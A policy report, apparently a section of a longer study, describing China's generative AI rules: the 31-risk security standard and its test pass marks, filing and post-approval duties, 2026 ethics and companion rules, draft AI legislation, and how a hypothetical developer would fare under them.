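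The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting separatism and spreading pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination. The others include copyright infringement, invasion of privacy and inaccurate medical information. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks and must update them every month. The assessors then take samples.

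| What they test | Smallest sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Answers, judged by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% show none of the 31 risks |
| Answers, judged by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% show none of the 31 risks |
| Questions the model must refuse | 300 | It refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model must answer | 300 | It refuses no more than 5% |
| Training data, judged by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
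| Training data, judged by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |

A company can't pass the assessment by making its chatbot refuse political questions. The model may refuse at most 15 of the 300 questions it is supposed to answer, and these include some about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". Its answers must also avoid the political risks at the top of the list.

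The company must keep records of where its training data came from, including contracts for data it bought. Before collecting data from a website or other source, it checks a sample, and it can't use the source if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". In the running example, the 10% software check would cover four trillion of the 40 trillion tokens of text.

None of the 31 risks is specifically about a model that can design a virus, break into computers or escape its developer's control. Assessors could include a question about nerve agents under terrorism or physical harm, but a model can give unacceptable answers to 100 of the 1,000 questions and still pass. A 90% pass mark may be tolerable when the unacceptable answers are insults, but it is far too low when they are working instructions for a weapon.

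Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, along with universities and government bodies. These companies know how the models work, but they also helped set the pass marks for their own products. CSET doubts that officials can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

### After approval

A provider that finds illegal content must stop its model from producing it, retrain the model if necessary and report the matter to the authorities. It must also report users who break the law with its service. Officials can inspect the provider and make it explain its training data and algorithms. If the provider refuses to correct a violation, they can suspend the service.

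These reports cover content and users. The Interim Measures have no equivalent of the European Code of Practice's five-day deadline for reporting stolen model weights. Their duties fall on companies that provide AI services, so a computing centre that only rents out chips has nothing to file under them. However, the Interim Measures build on general cybersecurity and data laws, which can create separate duties for AI companies and computing centres.

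Shanghai subsidises companies that rent AI computing power from a provider they aren't affiliated with, and the provider can apply on its customers' behalf through a city platform, according to the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026). Applying is voluntary, so this isn't a reporting duty, but a government that wanted to know who rents large clusters could add a few questions to such a form, and many companies would answer them to get the money.

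The filing system keeps poor track of new model versions. ChinaTalk found that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models shared a single entry and that few developers filed again after updating a model. The latest official figures suggest this hasn't changed much, since the CAC recorded 133 new filings in September and October 2026 but only one change to an existing filing. The national standard requires companies to reassess a model themselves after an important update, but a chatbot approved in 2024 could now run on a far more capable model that officials have never tested.

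In July 2026, the CAC announced that the first stage of a campaign against misuse of AI had dealt with more than 14,000 products that broke the rules, according to Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026). That is more than six times the number of services and applications on the official lists. Some of the 14,000 may have been approved and then broken other rules, but many had probably never filed.

### Newer rules for research and companions

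Two sets of rules from 2026 go beyond the original filing. 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, describe trial measures on ethics review that cover AI research and development inside companies as well as universities. An ethics committee reviews an organisation's projects and reports every year to a national platform. Outside experts must also review three kinds of high-risk project:

- systems combining humans and machines that strongly affect people's emotions or health
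- models able to guide public opinion
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety is critical.

This covers part of what the filing system leaves out. A powerful model for internal use might count as a highly autonomous system, but its developer could argue that it only advises researchers and that outside experts don't need to see it.

Since July 2026, providers of AI companions, such as virtual partners, have had to send a security assessment to the provincial cyberspace office when they launch or greatly change a service, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. These user thresholds suit a rule about emotional dependence, which becomes a bigger problem as more people use a service. They would be much less useful for finding a dangerous model used only by a few people in its developer's laboratory.

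### Plans for a national AI law

China still has no comprehensive AI law. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an official at the state planning agency, said the government would speed up work on one. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that the government also plans legislation on data, computing power and algorithms, as well as safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

The plan could greatly affect reporting. Standards for the whole life cycle could apply during training, long before a company files a chatbot, and legislation on computing power could create duties for cloud providers. But Wang's remarks confirm neither, and officials had already made similar promises. The justice minister said in March that work on AI legislation would speed up, and the planning agency said much the same in July. In September, China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system*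 (2026) reported that the minister of state security wanted a comprehensive system to control AI risks set up quickly.

Scholars have also written drafts, which aren't government policy. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China*, propose special duties for "critical AI". This would include general models that reach certain levels of computing, size and use, which the draft doesn't specify. A provider would have to register within seven working days of officials telling it that its AI was critical. Developers and providers would have to assess their critical AI at least once a year, report the results and promptly report security incidents. Officials could carry out random tests and, if they suspected a violation, inspect the premises.

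Because the annual assessment would apply to developers as well as providers, it could cover a model that a company uses only in-house, which would be a big improvement on the present system. However, registration would start only after officials had identified a model as critical, so they would need another way to find out about it. Requiring developers to notify them before a large training run would solve this problem.

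The draft requires less of computing centres. Operators would have to check their centres' security regularly, and a provincial government could put another operator in charge if serious risks arose. Operators would also have to use "secure and trustworthy" hardware and software, but the articles on computing infrastructure don't require them to report their customers or chips.

Zhang Linghan, who led the drafting, also helped write the national standard on generative AI, so some of these ideas may well reach the officials preparing the actual law. A draft from Zhejiang University followed in October 2026, according to Caixin.

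### A regulator that can refuse

China's regulator, the CAC, can hold up a model's release without first finding a violation, by withholding a filing number until the model passes the security assessment. The company therefore has to persuade the regulator, which is what many supporters of licensing in other countries want.

贾, in *厘清算法安全（影响）评估制度逻辑，加快提升人工智能治理水平*, makes a different argument in favour, that officials and companies could learn by using a non-binding technical document and then improve it. The document, published in February 2024, was the first from a national body in China to define what an assessment of an algorithm's safety should cover. A more detailed national standard followed a year later, roughly as 贾 argued could happen. The CAC could now add tests for hacking or biological weapons without building a new system, though it would need staff with very different skills.

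The strongest objection to China's system is political censorship. A 2024 draft of the standard mainly aimed to stop AI from generating content that the Communist Party finds objectionable, including criticism of its monopoly on power, according to CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*. The same tests cover pornography, bullying and hate speech, which many democracies also restrict. But the final standard still begins with political content, and the legal trigger for filing is influence on public opinion. Because censorship is one of the system's main purposes, another country would have to change the tests and the trigger before copying the system.

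Another country could use the same procedure to test for dangerous abilities instead. That would be much better, but a regulator that can delay a chatbot indefinitely could still use safety as an excuse to punish a company for its chatbot's answers about the government. Published pass marks, a deadline for decisions and a right to appeal to a court would reduce this risk.

China's procedure is not very transparent. ChinaTalk's sources contradicted each other and described the process as "poorly formalized and constantly changing". The CAC regularly publishes the number of approvals but not refusals, so outsiders can't tell how often a model fails or why. 刘 (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, similarly criticises the older algorithm registry for its disputed legal status, unclear limits on what companies must file, and lack of a proper system for disclosing information.

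An international supervisor would struggle to use the filings even if it trusted China's regulators to stand up to a leading national company. The Interim Measures require officials to keep commercial and state secrets confidential, and have no provision for sending filings abroad or to the new World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. The supervisor could learn from the public lists that a chatbot had passed, but not how much computing power its developer had used or how the model had performed.

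### The running example in China

Suppose the developer in the running example is Chinese, trains its first model in China from 1 January to 10 April 2027 and wants to release it as a chatbot there on 1 June. It doesn't have to notify the CAC before or during the training run. If it applies for the filing on the day training ends and the process takes the usual two to five months, approval will come between about 10 June and 10 September, after the planned release date.

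A company that already has an approved chatbot might switch it to a new model after running its own tests. The filing system delays newcomers more than established companies, even when their new models are equally powerful and could be equally dangerous.

If the developer keeps its model in-house, it won't need the filing. Its ethics committee should still review the project, and outside experts might have to review it too. The cloud provider and the leasing company don't have to file anything under the Interim Measures, whether or not the developer releases the model.
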